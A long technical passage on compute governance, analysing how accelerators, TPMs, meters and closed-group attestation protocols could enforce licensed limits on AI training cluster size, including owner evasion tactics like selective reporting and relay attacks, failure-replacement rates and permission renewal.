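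The owner decides whether to use the protection. Asad and Grunseid switched it on and off by changing a setting in each accelerator and starting the server in a different configuration. Nvidia tells customers to identify the workloads they want to protect. To enforce a cluster limit, the maker would have to remove the unprotected mode or limit the links to very low speed in that mode.

The H100 already supports a similar kind of refusal. When it starts in confidential mode, a hardware firewall blocks other accelerators from reading its protected memory over NVLink. Limiting clusters would also require making the block permanent and giving someone other than the owner control over the exceptions.

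### Meters for the remaining traffic

Even if NVLink traffic had to be encrypted, data could leave through the PCIe connection. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an owner could send data from one accelerator to its host processor and from there to accelerators elsewhere. PCIe encryption would not prevent this, because it protects data only as far as the host, where the owner's software can read it.

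Accelerators use PCIe to load training data and save results, so it cannot be blocked completely. O'Gara and colleagues suggest increasing its delay, which would disrupt the frequent exchanges within a training step more than occasional file transfers. But this would hardly affect low-communication methods that train for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Stopping those methods requires a limit on how much data crosses the link, and enforcing that limit requires a trustworthy count of the data.

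The H100 already has performance counters which, according to Ansari, record calculations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. Engineers use them to find out why a program is slow. Users can reset them, which is convenient for this work but a serious flaw for enforcement, because an accelerator could send 10 terabytes to another pod and its owner could set the counter to zero before the authority read it. The counters also record traffic without stopping it.

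O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters, which software could read but not change, and which would reset only in permitted circumstances. A meter that enforces a bandwidth limit could work like a prepaid balance:

A_new = min(A_max, A_old + r × t)

A is the number of bytes the accelerator may send, r is the permitted rate, t is the time since the last update and A_max is the maximum value of A. The port sends a message only if its size is no greater than A, then subtracts that size from A. Network equipment commonly limits traffic this way.

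If 256 accelerators equally share the Bureau's limit of 1 gigabyte per second, each accelerator's balance grows by about 3.9 megabytes per second. The maximum balance limits how much the pod can send at once. If each accelerator could accumulate 1 gigabyte, the pod could send 256 gigabytes in one burst, about an eighth of the gradients in the earlier example of a model with 1 trillion parameters. The balances would then take a little over four minutes to refill.

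Restarting an accelerator must also not refill its balance, or the owner could get more bandwidth by restarting the machines. To prevent this, the meter could start from zero each time or save its balance in permanent memory. For counters that change quickly, O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the value perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor to power a final save if the electricity fails. The meter also needs a clock that the owner cannot speed up, since a clock running at twice the correct rate would double the limit.

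A strict meter on every PCIe port could obstruct normal work. Training software regularly saves a copy of the model and its working values so that a run can continue after a fault. For the trillion-parameter model, the copy can take up as much as 16 terabytes, and sending it at 1 gigabyte per second would take nearly four and a half hours. A meter at the edge of the pod would avoid this if the pod included its own storage servers, but those servers and their connections would also have to be trustworthy.

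Meters could reveal some of what encryption is meant to hide. Confidential mode disables detailed timing and profiling tools because their readings could reveal a customer's secrets. A total byte count reveals less, but it could still show when a company trains and how its machines divide the work. The authority would therefore have to choose how often to read the meters, or have the accelerators apply the limit themselves without reporting the count.

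### Accelerator, network card or switch

The accelerator is the most secure place for the control because all its data pass through its own ports. An owner would have to defeat the protection on many chips to build a large cluster, although a few compromised chips could still serve as bridges between pods. The disadvantage is that usually only the maker can change an accelerator's circuits or signed firmware, and accelerators already in use cannot gain new circuits.

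Network cards are easier to replace. Petrie and Aarne consider them strong candidates because modern cards have programmable processors and can encrypt traffic at up to 100 gigabytes per second. Amazon already uses its own network cards to separate cloud customers, and it installs its own cards in Nvidia's racks. A regulator could require an approved card in each server, perhaps without help from the accelerator's maker. However, the owner can swap the approved card for an ordinary one unless the accelerator rejects other cards.

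Network cards are also becoming less suitable for enforcing limits as direct links join larger groups of accelerators. With H100 servers, traffic among more than eight accelerators normally passes through network cards, but 72 accelerators in a Rubin rack can work together without using one. A control on the network cards could not enforce a limit of 64 accelerators there, though it could still restrict how many racks work together.

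Switches are even further from the accelerators, and the owner may be able to connect the machines without them. Some switches also add up gradients in transit to save time, and if the data is encrypted, they have to decrypt it first. Petrie and Aarne would give such switches the same security processors and keys as the accelerators, which means more devices to protect. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that limits in network equipment could affect users who have nothing to do with AI.

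The accelerator therefore has to help enforce the limit, or a hostile owner could easily avoid it. A network card or switch can do some of this work, but the accelerator must block fast data exchange through any other route.

### Three designs and the place of the TPM

The smallest change would be to keep the server's TPM and modify the accelerator's firmware. Nvidia's accelerators reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for internal tasks. One of them, which communicates with the driver on the host, can access everything in the chip, including its memory controllers. New firmware on these processors could require authorisation before opening the links, or make encryption compulsory where the chip has the circuits for it. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would require occasional permission from the manufacturer or a regulator.

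The accelerator's firmware might need a count of the permissions the owner has already used but have no secure permanent memory to store it. In this design, the TPM's counter could provide that count. At each start, the accelerator would send the TPM a random number, and the TPM would return a signed message containing that number and the counter's value. The accelerator would check the signature and open its links only if the count was within the limit. Eight accelerators could each do this once in about a second.

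This works only if every accelerator stores the public key of one particular TPM. Otherwise the owner could attach a new TPM with a lower count. The manufacturer would have to record the pairing when it assembles the server and have a procedure for replacing a faulty TPM. An accelerator with its own secure memory does not need the TPM to keep the count. The authority can also encrypt permissions for the accelerator's key, so it does not need the TPM to deliver them.

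Existing accelerators might be able to use this design, but only if their owners installed the new firmware. A chip can reject firmware older than its current version, but this does not force the owner to accept an update. The manufacturer would have to require the update for something else the owner wanted, or install the firmware before selling the chip.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report by Aarne and colleagues, proposes another design, which puts a dedicated security module in the accelerator. The module has its own private key, checks the firmware and signs reports for a verifier. It can also require a certificate that an authority renews periodically, and slow or stop the accelerator if the certificate expires. To enforce a cluster limit, the module would also have to control the link keys and the meters.

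This module performs the TPM's main functions inside the chip whose links need control, so neither the host processor nor the owner's software has to supply the facts or carry out the decision. The server's TPM could still provide evidence about the host, for example that it had started with approved storage software, but the limit on the links would not depend on that evidence.

The third design adds a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator and applies rules to its use. In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor. It can count traffic, control the encryption keys and block connections without relying on the accelerator's firmware. The design does not depend on the accelerator's internal details, so it might work with several makes. A sealed enclosure would keep the owner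 from wiring around the processor.

Checking all traffic is demanding. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, an H100 exchanges about 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, counting both directions, and about 3,000 with its memory. They estimate that encrypting the NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to about 3% of the H100's. They assume roughly 75 operations per byte:

900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 = 67.5 × 10¹² operations per second

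The H100 can perform about 1,980 × 10¹² simple operations per second, and 67.5 × 10¹² is 3.4% of that. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently. Petrie and Aarne would also accept an easier version, in which the guarantee processor reads the traffic from a buffer and controls the keys while other circuits do the encryption. Ansari notes that there is no published work yet on how much the full design would slow the accelerator, and that relying on one processor creates a single point of failure.

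The guarantee processor is meant to enforce many kinds of rules, including limits on the total computing used to train a model. For some of these rules, it would have to repeat samples of the accelerator's calculations, which might take about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip. Enforcing a cluster limit alone takes much less, because the processor only has to control keys and count bytes. A smaller security module is therefore more attractive if the authority wants no other rules.

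Petrie and Aarne include TPM processors among the existing components that could meet at least a minimal version of their requirements. A standard TPM cannot run general programs or keep up with the traffic, so it could not be the whole guarantee processor, but its circuits could store keys and sign reports within a larger design. They also consider the plug-in board that manages a server, because the board is easy to replace and has access to power readings. But like the motherboard's TPM, that board is not on the main data path, and an owner could more easily give it false information.

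| Design | Main change | Whose help it needs | Role of the server's TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM and accelerator firmware | New signed firmware, and a pairing between each accelerator and a TPM | Accelerator maker and server maker | Could store counters and provide evidence about the host |
| On-chip security module | New circuits inside the accelerator | Accelerator maker | Optional evidence about the host |
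| Guarantee processor on the data path | A new processor and a sealed enclosure | Accelerator maker, or another firm for an add-on version | None necessary, though TPM circuits could be part of the processor |

### How long it would take

Ansari rates the readiness of these mechanisms from a review of literature published between 2022 and 2026. His four grades are based on technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a proven system). "Near-term" corresponds to levels 4 to 6 and means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" corresponds to levels 2 and 3, and "speculative" to level 1. Where his sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious grade.

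| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Limits on cluster size outside the accelerator | Near-term |
| Remote attestation based on existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that can withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Meters on the accelerator that count calculations | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor that produces verifiable records | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links inside the accelerator | Speculative |

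The last rating may be too pessimistic about the components. Ansari, citing earlier work, wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing did not yet support jobs spanning several accelerators, but Asad and Grunseid were running such jobs on eight B200s by June. Commercial products now offer link encryption. A product that makes encryption compulsory, meters the other routes and lets someone other than the owner control the keys is still speculative.

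Published estimates suggest that new circuits would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to reach all the accelerators useful for the most advanced training. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for makers to add the hardware to all leading accelerators, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to stop being useful for that training. The second range is based on Epoch AI's data about installed Nvidia chips. If the makers had started in October 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and mid-2034.

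Aarne and colleagues reached a similar estimate. According to Ansari, they estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development and that sufficiently wide use would take another four years, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Aarne contributed to both. Petrie and Aarne call their figure for the design stage rough, since Nvidia does not publish its schedules.

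Some of this work may already be done, because Blackwell and Rubin include link encryption. Firmware changes, add-on processors and network cards could all arrive sooner than new circuits. Petrie and Aarne concentrate on these options partly because they want a system ready for large data centres by 2027, and new circuits would take too long even by their shortest estimate.

The estimate also assumes that the stock of accelerators keeps growing quickly. If growth slows, older chips will remain a significant part of the total for longer. Older chips also keep working after they are no longer competitive. An owner with enough H100s could keep building unrestricted clusters, though the same training run would need more machines and electricity than on newer chips.

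## Proving which accelerators belong to a cluster

Suppose an owner has permission to join 1,024 accelerators into a cluster but has bought 1,500. Each accelerator can sign a report showing that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. The owner joins all 1,500 but passes the licensing authority's challenge to only 1,024 of them. The authority receives 1,024 valid and accurate reports, but the cluster has 476 more accelerators than the permission allows.

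O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting. Ordinary attestation is good at detecting altered devices, but the 476 missing accelerators may not have been altered. A report describes only the device that signs it, so collecting more reports of the same kind does not help reveal the missing ones.

To prove the size of a cluster, a protocol has to establish four properties:

| Property | What the owner could do without it | What can establish it |
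|---|---|---|
| Each device is genuine | Invent accelerators in software, or use ones that ignore the limit | The maker's certificate and a signed report on the firmware |
| Each device is counted once | Give two accelerators the same identity, or put one accelerator in two groups | A register with one identity per chip |
| All connected devices are included | Leave some accelerators out | Proof that the reporting accelerators reject all others |
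| The evidence is current | Send reports from before the cluster grew | A fresh random number and an expiry time |

The accelerators' existing reports provide much of the evidence for the first and last properties. A register of the kind in the second row mostly requires record-keeping, provided that nobody can copy a private key from one chip to another. The third property is the hardest to prove, because the authority cannot challenge an accelerator it does not know about. The accelerators that do report must therefore supply evidence that they would refuse to exchange data with any others.

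### Why a cap on partners does not limit the cluster

One version of the adjustable cap limits the number of partners each accelerator can have. This version is easy to enforce because an accelerator can count its own partners without information about the rest of the cluster, but it does not limit the cluster's size.

For example, an owner could connect 1,000 accelerators in a ring, where each exchanges data only with its two neighbours. A cap of eight partners would not block any of these links. The ring is a standard pattern for averaging gradients, so the owner would not need unusual software. Each accelerator divides its gradients into 1,000 pieces. In every round, it sends one piece to the next accelerator, which adds its own values to that piece. After 999 rounds, each accelerator has the complete sum for one piece, and another 999 rounds distribute the sums to all the accelerators.

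If there are N accelerators and a full set of gradients has size G, each accelerator sends:

data sent = 2 × (N − 1) / N × G

With a cap of eight, at most nine accelerators can all exchange data directly. Each accelerator sends 1.78 G in a ring of nine and 1.998 G in a ring of 1,000, only 12% more. The larger ring also needs 1,998 rounds instead of 16, and every round adds a short delay. Asad and Grunseid measured 14.5 microseconds for a short encrypted message. At that speed, the delays in the larger ring add up to about 29 milliseconds, while a training step for a large model usually takes several seconds.

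A tree has fewer delays. If the accelerator at the centre has eight partners, and each accelerator further out has seven partners beyond it, the number within four links of the centre is:

8 + 8 × 7 + 8 × 7² + 8 × 7³ = 3,200

A lower cap on partners per accelerator would rule out this tree but not the ring, which needs only two. A cap of one would limit the cluster's size, but only by restricting it to two accelerators.

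### Closed groups

The authority could instead sign a list of permitted partners for each accelerator, but this fails in the same way if the lists differ. For example, the authority could number the accelerators and let each one exchange data with the four before it and the four after it. Each list would have at most eight names, and both sides would have permission for every link, but data could still pass along the chain through all 1,500 accelerators.

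The permitted group has to be closed, meaning that any two accelerators that accept each other must also accept exactly the same list of members. An accelerator can then send data only to others on its list. Because those accelerators have the same list, the data stays within the group however many times it is passed on. If no list has more than 1,024 names, no cluster can have more than 1,024 members, whether they are connected in a ring, a tree or any other pattern.

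Accelerators can enforce this in two ways. Before opening a link, two accelerators can compare hashes of their signed lists and refuse to connect if the hashes differ. Alternatively, all members can encrypt their traffic with a shared group key that no other device has. The second method needs the link encryption hardware of newer accelerators, but it protects every message, not only the start of a connection.

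The two methods can also be combined. In simplified form, each accelerator would compute the key for its outgoing data as follows:

traffic key = H(group key ‖ hash of the member list ‖ sender's identifier)

Accelerators with different lists would then compute different keys, so they couldn't read each other's data. Including the sender's identifier gives each sender its own key. This matters because AES-GCM, the encryption method Petrie and Aarne suggest, becomes insecure if two senders use the same key and message number for different data.

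Each accelerator may belong to only one group at a time. If one accelerator held the keys to two groups of 1,024, it could pass gradients between them and turn them into a cluster of 2,047. Closing a group controls only its encrypted links. Data can still leave through the host processor, so the accelerators would also need meters on that route.

### A group protocol, step by step

A protocol for a group of 1,024 could work like this:

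1. **Enrolment.** The maker gives the authority the public key of every accelerator it produces. The authority enters each key in a register once.
2. **Fresh challenge.** The owner names the 1,024 accelerators to be joined. The authority sends all of them the same random number, with its signature and a deadline.
3. **Individual evidence.** Each accelerator deletes any earlier group key and creates a temporary key pair. It then signs a report that contains the random number, its firmware measurements and the temporary public key.
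4. **Signed member list.** The authority checks that the reports come from 1,024 different registered accelerators, that all run firmware which enforces the list, and that none belongs to another current group. It then signs a list of the members with a group number and an expiry time.
5. **Group key.** One accelerator generates the group key, encrypts a copy with each member's temporary public key and sends out the copies. Each member checks the signed list, decrypts its copy inside its own security processor and opens its links.
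6. **Renewal.** Before the list expires, the authority sends a new random number and the group repeats the process. An accelerator without a renewed list deletes the group key, which closes its links.

In the fifth step, the authority could generate the group key itself, but then it could decrypt the owner's traffic. If an accelerator generates the key instead, the authority controls who receives it without ever having it.

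The other 476 accelerators cannot join this group, because they are not on the list and none of the encrypted copies is for them. The protocol shows that no accelerator outside the list can exchange data with the 1,024 over the encrypted links, which is what a cluster limit needs. It does not show whether the other 476 exist. The owner could still connect those to each other if they were older chips without the restriction.

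A server's TPM could take part in the first three steps on behalf of the host, using its own registered key and a quote, but the accelerators would still have to report separately.

The protocol is cheap because every accelerator reports once to one verifier. If the accelerators instead had to check one another, the number of pairs would be:

1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776

| | One verifier | Every pair |
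|---|---|---|
| Checks for 1,024 devices | 1,024 reports | 523,776 pairs |
| Signatures by each device | 1 | 1,023 |
| Signing time at a tenth of a second each | 0.1 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Checks for 100,000 devices | 100,000 reports | about 5 billion pairs |

The signing times assume a typical TPM chip, and an accelerator's own security processor may be faster. The amount of data is small either way. If each report with its certificates is 10 kilobytes, the authority receives about 10 megabytes in total. At 32 bytes per identifier, the member list is about 33 kilobytes.

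The pairwise checks also prove less, because even if all 523,776 succeed, they show only that these 1,024 accelerators are genuine and don't rule out an undeclared 1,025th.

### Standards for composite devices and groups

Much of the vocabulary for such a protocol already exists. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334, describes a general model of attestation. An attester produces evidence, a verifier evaluates it, and a relying party acts on the result. In the "passport model", the attester receives the result from the verifier and shows it to others. The signed member list works similarly, because accelerators can rely on the authority's check instead of repeating it.

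RFC 9334 also covers composite devices, which have several parts that each need checking. Its main example is a large network router with several slots. Each slot produces its own evidence. The main slot, called the lead attester, collects all of this evidence and adds evidence about the layout of the whole router.

In a cluster, the lead attester would probably be the owner's management server. It could not forge an accelerator's signature, but it could leave some accelerators out of the layout. The verifier could detect an omission only if it already had a list of the accelerators that should be there. RFC 9334 is an informational document that describes roles and messages but does not specify a protocol, so the designers of a cluster limit would have to solve this problem themselves.

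A later IETF draft, *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), came closer to the problem of counting. It says a verifier should consider whether each part has passed a check the verifier trusts, whether the part is properly connected, and whether there is an appropriate number of parts. Its example is a car whose wheels attest separately. Three wheels are too few, but five may be acceptable if one is in the spare-wheel holder. To apply the same rule to a cluster, the verifier would need trustworthy evidence of where any extra accelerator is.

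The draft also explains why the main processor is a poor source of that evidence. On old buses, the processor could directly read the memory of every attached card. On newer ones such as PCIe and InfiniBand, each component's own firmware controls what the processor can read, so altered firmware can hide the changes by returning the expected data. Richardson and colleagues therefore have each such component sign its own evidence. Their March version contained no security analysis yet, and in August 2026 they closed the draft and moved the work to a wiki.

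Another draft, *Attester Groups for Remote Attestation* (Labiod, Lamouchi and colleagues, 2026), proposes giving a group of attesters a shared identifier that stays the same as members join and leave. Its examples are an AI cluster, a group of 1,000 aircraft and a fleet of 70,000 vehicles. In the AI cluster, a master node would receive the challenge, collect signed evidence from every node and send it to the verifier. The nodes could also agree on session keys for communicating with each other during attestation, which resembles the fifth step of the group protocol.

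Labiod and colleagues want to assure a cloud customer that the machines running a job are trustworthy. The customer learns which machines belong to the group from the operator's management system. This is reasonable if the operator is honest, but it lets a hostile owner control the one fact that a cluster limit depends on. The draft is also at an early stage. It defines attester groups as having no leader, although its AI example has a master node, and the security section of the July 2026 version is still empty. It is a proposal by individuals that the IETF has not endorsed.

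For a single server, an IETF (2026) draft from May proposes a standard format for a protected virtual machine to report evidence about its devices to an outside verifier. The format would make it easier to combine reports from different makers' accelerators, but it would not show whether the reports covered every server.

### Collective attestation

Researchers have worked for more than a decade on attesting large groups of devices, mainly sensors, drones and other small connected machines. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 protocols for this purpose.

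The first was SEDA, from 2015. According to *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020), it arranges the devices in a tree. Each device checks the ones directly below it, combines their results with its own and passes a single report upwards, so the verifier need not process a separate report from every device. A later protocol, SANA, combines the devices' signatures into one that is shorter than the separate signatures together.

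A tree is fast because devices on the same level can work at the same time. If each device has two others below it, 20 levels are enough for just over a million devices. At a tenth of a second per level, their results would reach the top in about two seconds. This fits with *SEDAT* (2021), which reports that the first large-scale protocol, apparently SEDA, can check a million devices in seconds. That figure presumably comes from a simulation, since a test on a million physical devices is implausible.

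A licensing authority would gain little from this speed, because it can easily process 1,024 separate reports. Combining the reports would also remove useful detail. In Ahmadi and colleagues' comparison, seven of the designs give only a yes or no for the whole group, and ten check only a sample of the devices, so neither kind provides enough information to compile a member list. In a tree, an owner who took over one device near the top could also falsify the results for everything below it, unless the verifier received the original signatures.

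*ERASMUS* (2017) describes a range of possible results, from a single yes or no to the state of each device and a map of their connections. A cluster limit needs something close to the most detailed result, but most of the protocols that Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed measure only the program in a device's memory. The verifier may store the number of devices in advance, which makes it easy to notice a missing device but not an extra one.

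SEDA, SANA and a third protocol, LISA, need the connections between devices to stay almost unchanged during a check. This is a major problem for moving drones, but a data centre could manage it because its accelerators are bolted into racks. ERASMUS avoids the requirement by having each device measure itself on a schedule, so that only a fraction of the devices are busy at any moment. Staggering the measurements could slow training, because the accelerators regularly wait for the slowest among them. If each measurement interrupts an accelerator for a tenth of a second, 1,024 interruptions at different times could delay the job by up to 102 seconds, whereas simultaneous interruptions would delay it by a tenth of a second. A separate security processor could avoid the interruptions.

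An attacker who can trigger attestation at will can keep a whole network busy, so SANA requires a token from a trusted party before devices respond. This protection is worth adopting in the group protocol, where the authority's signature on the challenge serves the same purpose.

The main obstacle to using the rest is that these protocols let the owner decide which devices to include. *ESAU* (2026), for example, defines its goal as checking all devices in a swarm "authenticated by the device owner". Its security definition is demanding, since it lets the attacker alter software on any device and change any message. But a protocol can meet this definition and still miss the 476 accelerators that the owner chose not to mention.

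### Machines and racks

Google already runs large-scale attestation of machines with many separate parts. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) explains that a server may have separate roots of trust for its main processor, its programmable network card and other parts. Google signs a policy for each server that lists every root of trust the server should contain. Each entry gives the part's unique identity, expected firmware and measurements, and position in the server. The policy also has a serial number so Google can revoke old versions.

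Before the scheduler assigns a job, it fetches the policy from the server and challenges every root of trust on the list. The server's management controller relays the messages, but it needs no special trust because it cannot forge the signatures. If everything matches, the server receives the job and short-lived credentials to use Google's network services. If not, it gets no customer work and an automated system tries to repair it. Google reports that most failures come from faulty software updates, not attacks.

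This is close to what a cluster limit needs. The verifier checks the server against a signed list instead of relying on the server to report its contents, and a server that fails the check receives no workloads. An authority could write a similar policy for a cluster, with one entry for each accelerator.

Google both writes the list and applies it. It knows what is in its servers because its own systems record every assembly and repair, and it has no reason to deceive itself. An authority would have to rely on the maker's records and the owner's declarations. The policy also works best for finding missing or substituted parts. An added part that the policy does not mention receives no challenge, so the attestation can succeed with it in place. In a closed group, the accelerators themselves would have to reject it.

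Nvidia already protects eight H100s, or a Rubin rack of 72 accelerators, as a single unit. Checking a rack as a unit could simplify the authority's work, because the maker determines which accelerators the rack contains. A permission for 1,024 accelerators would cover 14 complete racks, with 16 accelerators left over. But racks have network connections to each other, and valid reports from all 14 would not rule out a connected fifteenth, so the same closed-group rule would be needed between racks.

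O'Gara and colleagues still list most of this as open research. They ask how to combine the attestations of individual devices into a system that controls how many are connected, and how to attest remotely that a fixed set of devices is intact.

### Relayed attestations

A valid TPM quote proves that some genuine TPM signed it, but not that the TPM is in the machine the verifier meant to check. Suppose the verifier challenges server 17, which is running unapproved software. Server 17 forwards the challenge to server 900, an idle machine with approved software, and returns that machine's quote as its own. The signature is valid and the random number is fresh, so the quote passes both checks. Security researchers call this a relay attack, or sometimes a cuckoo attack.

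The authority can record which TPM belongs to server 17 and reject a quote from any other TPM. This stops an owner from submitting another server's quote as server 17's, but not from moving the TPM itself to another server.

Another approach is to measure how quickly the reply arrives, since a relayed message has further to travel. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond late could have come from up to 150 kilometres away. A TPM takes far longer than a millisecond to sign, and the time varies, so the authority could not use reply times to tell apart two racks in the same building, or even two nearby cities. A special circuit that answered within nanoseconds, which a standard TPM lacks, would be more precise because each metre of cable adds about 10 nanoseconds to the round trip.

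The TPM's evidence can also be tied to a second root of trust that is harder to move, such as one built into the main processor. Richardson and colleagues describe machines where both roots collect evidence about the same software, and one includes the other's signed evidence in its own report. The root that produces the combined report has to check the other's signature, or it becomes what they call a "signing fool", which will certify anything it receives. An attacker would then have to relay consistent evidence from both roots, but could still do so by taking both sets from server 900 and presenting them as server 17's.

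Physical checks can fill part of this gap. The maker can attach the TPM permanently and pair it with the processor, and inspectors can compare serial numbers and seals. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes several attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust only devices in a secure place, such as its own premises. A licensing authority usually lacks this security because the devices are on the owner's premises.

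The group protocol makes relaying much less useful by delivering the group key to the chip that signed the report. If accelerator 17 passes its challenge to accelerator 900, the key comes back encrypted for accelerator 900, which is the only one that can use it to open links. The authority may be wrong about where that member is, but the group still has no more than 1,024 members. A TPM cannot protect accelerators in the same way, because any key it releases must be sent to another component before it can encrypt their traffic.

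## Issuing, changing and withdrawing permission

A member list can go out of date soon after the authority signs it if an accelerator fails, the owner asks for a larger group, or the authority decides that it allowed too much. The accelerators therefore need a way to recognise the newest permission, even when the owner prefers an older one.

### One permission from issue to expiry

Suppose the authority allows an owner to link 1,024 accelerators into a group. It signs a permission file containing a group number, the member list, a limit on traffic leaving the group, a sequence number and an expiry date. Each accelerator checks the signature, looks for its identity on the list, and compares the sequence number with the highest one it has accepted. If the permission is newer and has not expired, the accelerator stores the sequence number and opens its links.

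| Date | Authority's decision | Sequence number | Members | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | First permission | 1 | 1,024 | 31 March |
| 21 March | Renewal | 2 | 1,024 | 30 April |
| 10 April | Reduction | 3 | 256 | 10 May |
| 10 May | No renewal | – | – | – |

The renewal comes ten days early, so the job can continue through a short loss of contact. After 10 May, the accelerators close their links without a message from anyone.

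On 10 April, the owner has no reason to install the reduction, since permission 2 still works. The authority can ask for signed reports of the sequence number and penalise an owner who has not updated, but the hardware will allow the larger group for another 20 days. Shorter permissions make reductions take effect sooner but must be renewed more often.

### Reusing an old permission

Once the accelerators have installed permission 3, they reject permission 2 because its sequence number is lower. The owner can bypass this check by restoring an earlier copy of the memory that holds the number. After 30 April, the owner would also have to set the accelerators' clocks back. A fresh challenge prevents both methods from working. The accelerator chooses a random number at each start, and the authority includes it in the signed permission, so an old permission contains the wrong number. However,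 the accelerator must then contact the authority at each start before it can open its links.

A TPM can protect a permission in all these ways if it holds the secret that the permission unlocks. For example, the secret might be a group's key, with a policy that releases it only while a counter reads 2. Once the counter reads 3, that policy never releases the key again, whatever old files the owner restores. But the counter advances only when someone sends the TPM a command, and the owner's software can decline to send it. The authority could refuse further permissions until the TPM signs a statement that the counter has reached 3, though this does not affect an owner who is content with the old permission.

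The TPM's clock counts only hours of operation, so it cannot enforce a calendar date by itself. A signed approval that is valid only for the current session avoids both problems but again requires contact with the authority.

The server's TPM also does not protect a number that the accelerator stores. Suppose the accelerator keeps its highest sequence number in a flash memory chip on its board. The owner copies the chip's contents in March, installs permission 3 in April to satisfy the authority, and then writes the March copy back. The accelerator reads the old number and accepts permission 2. A counter in the TPM may correctly hold 3, but the accelerator does not check it. Signing the stored record would not help, because the March copy also has a valid signature.

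If the accelerator's firmware read a paired TPM's counter at every start, the accelerator could save the counter's value with each record and reject any record whose value was lower than the current one. But if the power failed after the TPM advanced the counter and before the accelerator saved its record, the accelerator would reject a legitimate permission, and the owner would need the authority's help to recover. Using protected memory inside the accelerator is simpler.

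### Offline licensing for one accelerator

Offline licensing, an idea from the earlier CNAS and RAND reports, makes an accelerator refuse to compute without a signed licence. The owner can load the licence by hand, so the machine needs no network connection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. It measures use in clock cycles, so it does not depend on a calendar:

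1. The accelerator verifies its firmware and looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence has a valid signature, names this accelerator, grants a plausible number of cycles and has a higher number than any licence used before.
3. If it finds no valid licence, it refuses to compute and requests one.
4. If it finds one, it records the licence number as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
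5. It counts down as it runs. At zero, it stops and looks for the next licence.

Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100, this lasts about a week. Any unused allowance disappears when the accelerator loses power.

Petrie gives high importance to firmware verification that also blocks older versions, and to permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily change. Each accelerator also needs an identifier that is hard to alter, or the owner could use one licence on thousands of them. He gives medium importance to signed reports of the firmware version and licence use, duplicate meters, and protection against tampering. Petrie infers from an Nvidia product description that the H100 has the most important features, but it is unclear how much protected memory is free. He estimates that a prototype would take three months and a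 more robust version six.

The amount of memory limits how many used licences the accelerator can record. Petrie prefers to keep this record in fuses, tiny links in the chip that the accelerator can burn out but not restore. He guesses that tens or hundreds of fuses may be unused. If each licence lasts a week and burns one fuse, 100 fuses would last just under two years, or less if the accelerator restarts often. For 100 fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. An accelerator without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a fresh request each time it starts.

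The firmware must also be free of serious flaws, because an owner who benefits from a flaw will not install the corrected version.

### From one accelerator to a group

Petrie's licences do not limit clusters, because an owner with 1,500 individually licensed accelerators can join them all. A group licence would need several changes:

| | Licence for one accelerator | Licence for a group |
|---|---|---|
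| Who may use it | The accelerator it names | Every member of a closed list |
| What it allows | A number of clock cycles | Fast links to the other members |
| What happens at the end | The accelerator stops | The links close, but each accelerator can still compute alone |
| When the owner needs a new one | When the cycles run out, or after a restart | At expiry, and whenever the membership changes |
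| Effect of one missed update | One accelerator stops | One accelerator drops out, which may interrupt the whole job |

Cycles are also a poor way to set when a group's licence expires. A licence without a date remains valid until someone uses it, so an owner could save licences for a large cluster and use them after the authority no longer wanted to permit it. To limit such stockpiling, Petrie suggests that regulators require signed proof of use before they issue more licences. A calendar date or a fresh challenge would be safer for a group.

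### Replacing failed accelerators

Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a rough failure rate. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributes 148 of these interruptions to faulty accelerators and another 72 to the accelerators' memory. If all 220 led to a replacement, the monthly rate would be:

220 / 16,384 × 30 / 54 = 0.75%

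| Accelerators | Replacements per month, counting 148 failures | Replacements per month, counting all 220 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (a pod) | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1,024 | 5 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 750 |

A restart clears some faults, so even 148 may be too many. But a technician who swaps a whole board changes the identities of eight accelerators at once. At the higher rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators loses about one per hour.

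This rules out fuses as the memory for group permissions. If each replacement requires a new sequence number, a group of 1,024 uses up 100 fuses in about 13 months, and a cluster of 100,000 in four days. The accelerators would need rewritable protected memory or a fresh challenge each time.

The authority can avoid some of these updates by including spares on the member list. The spares have to count towards the limit, because the owner could otherwise run them alongside the rest. If failures are independent, 12 spares are enough for a group of 1,024 in about 95% of months, which leaves 1,012 accelerators for the job. A pod of 256 needs four spares, and a cluster of 100,000 needs about 790.

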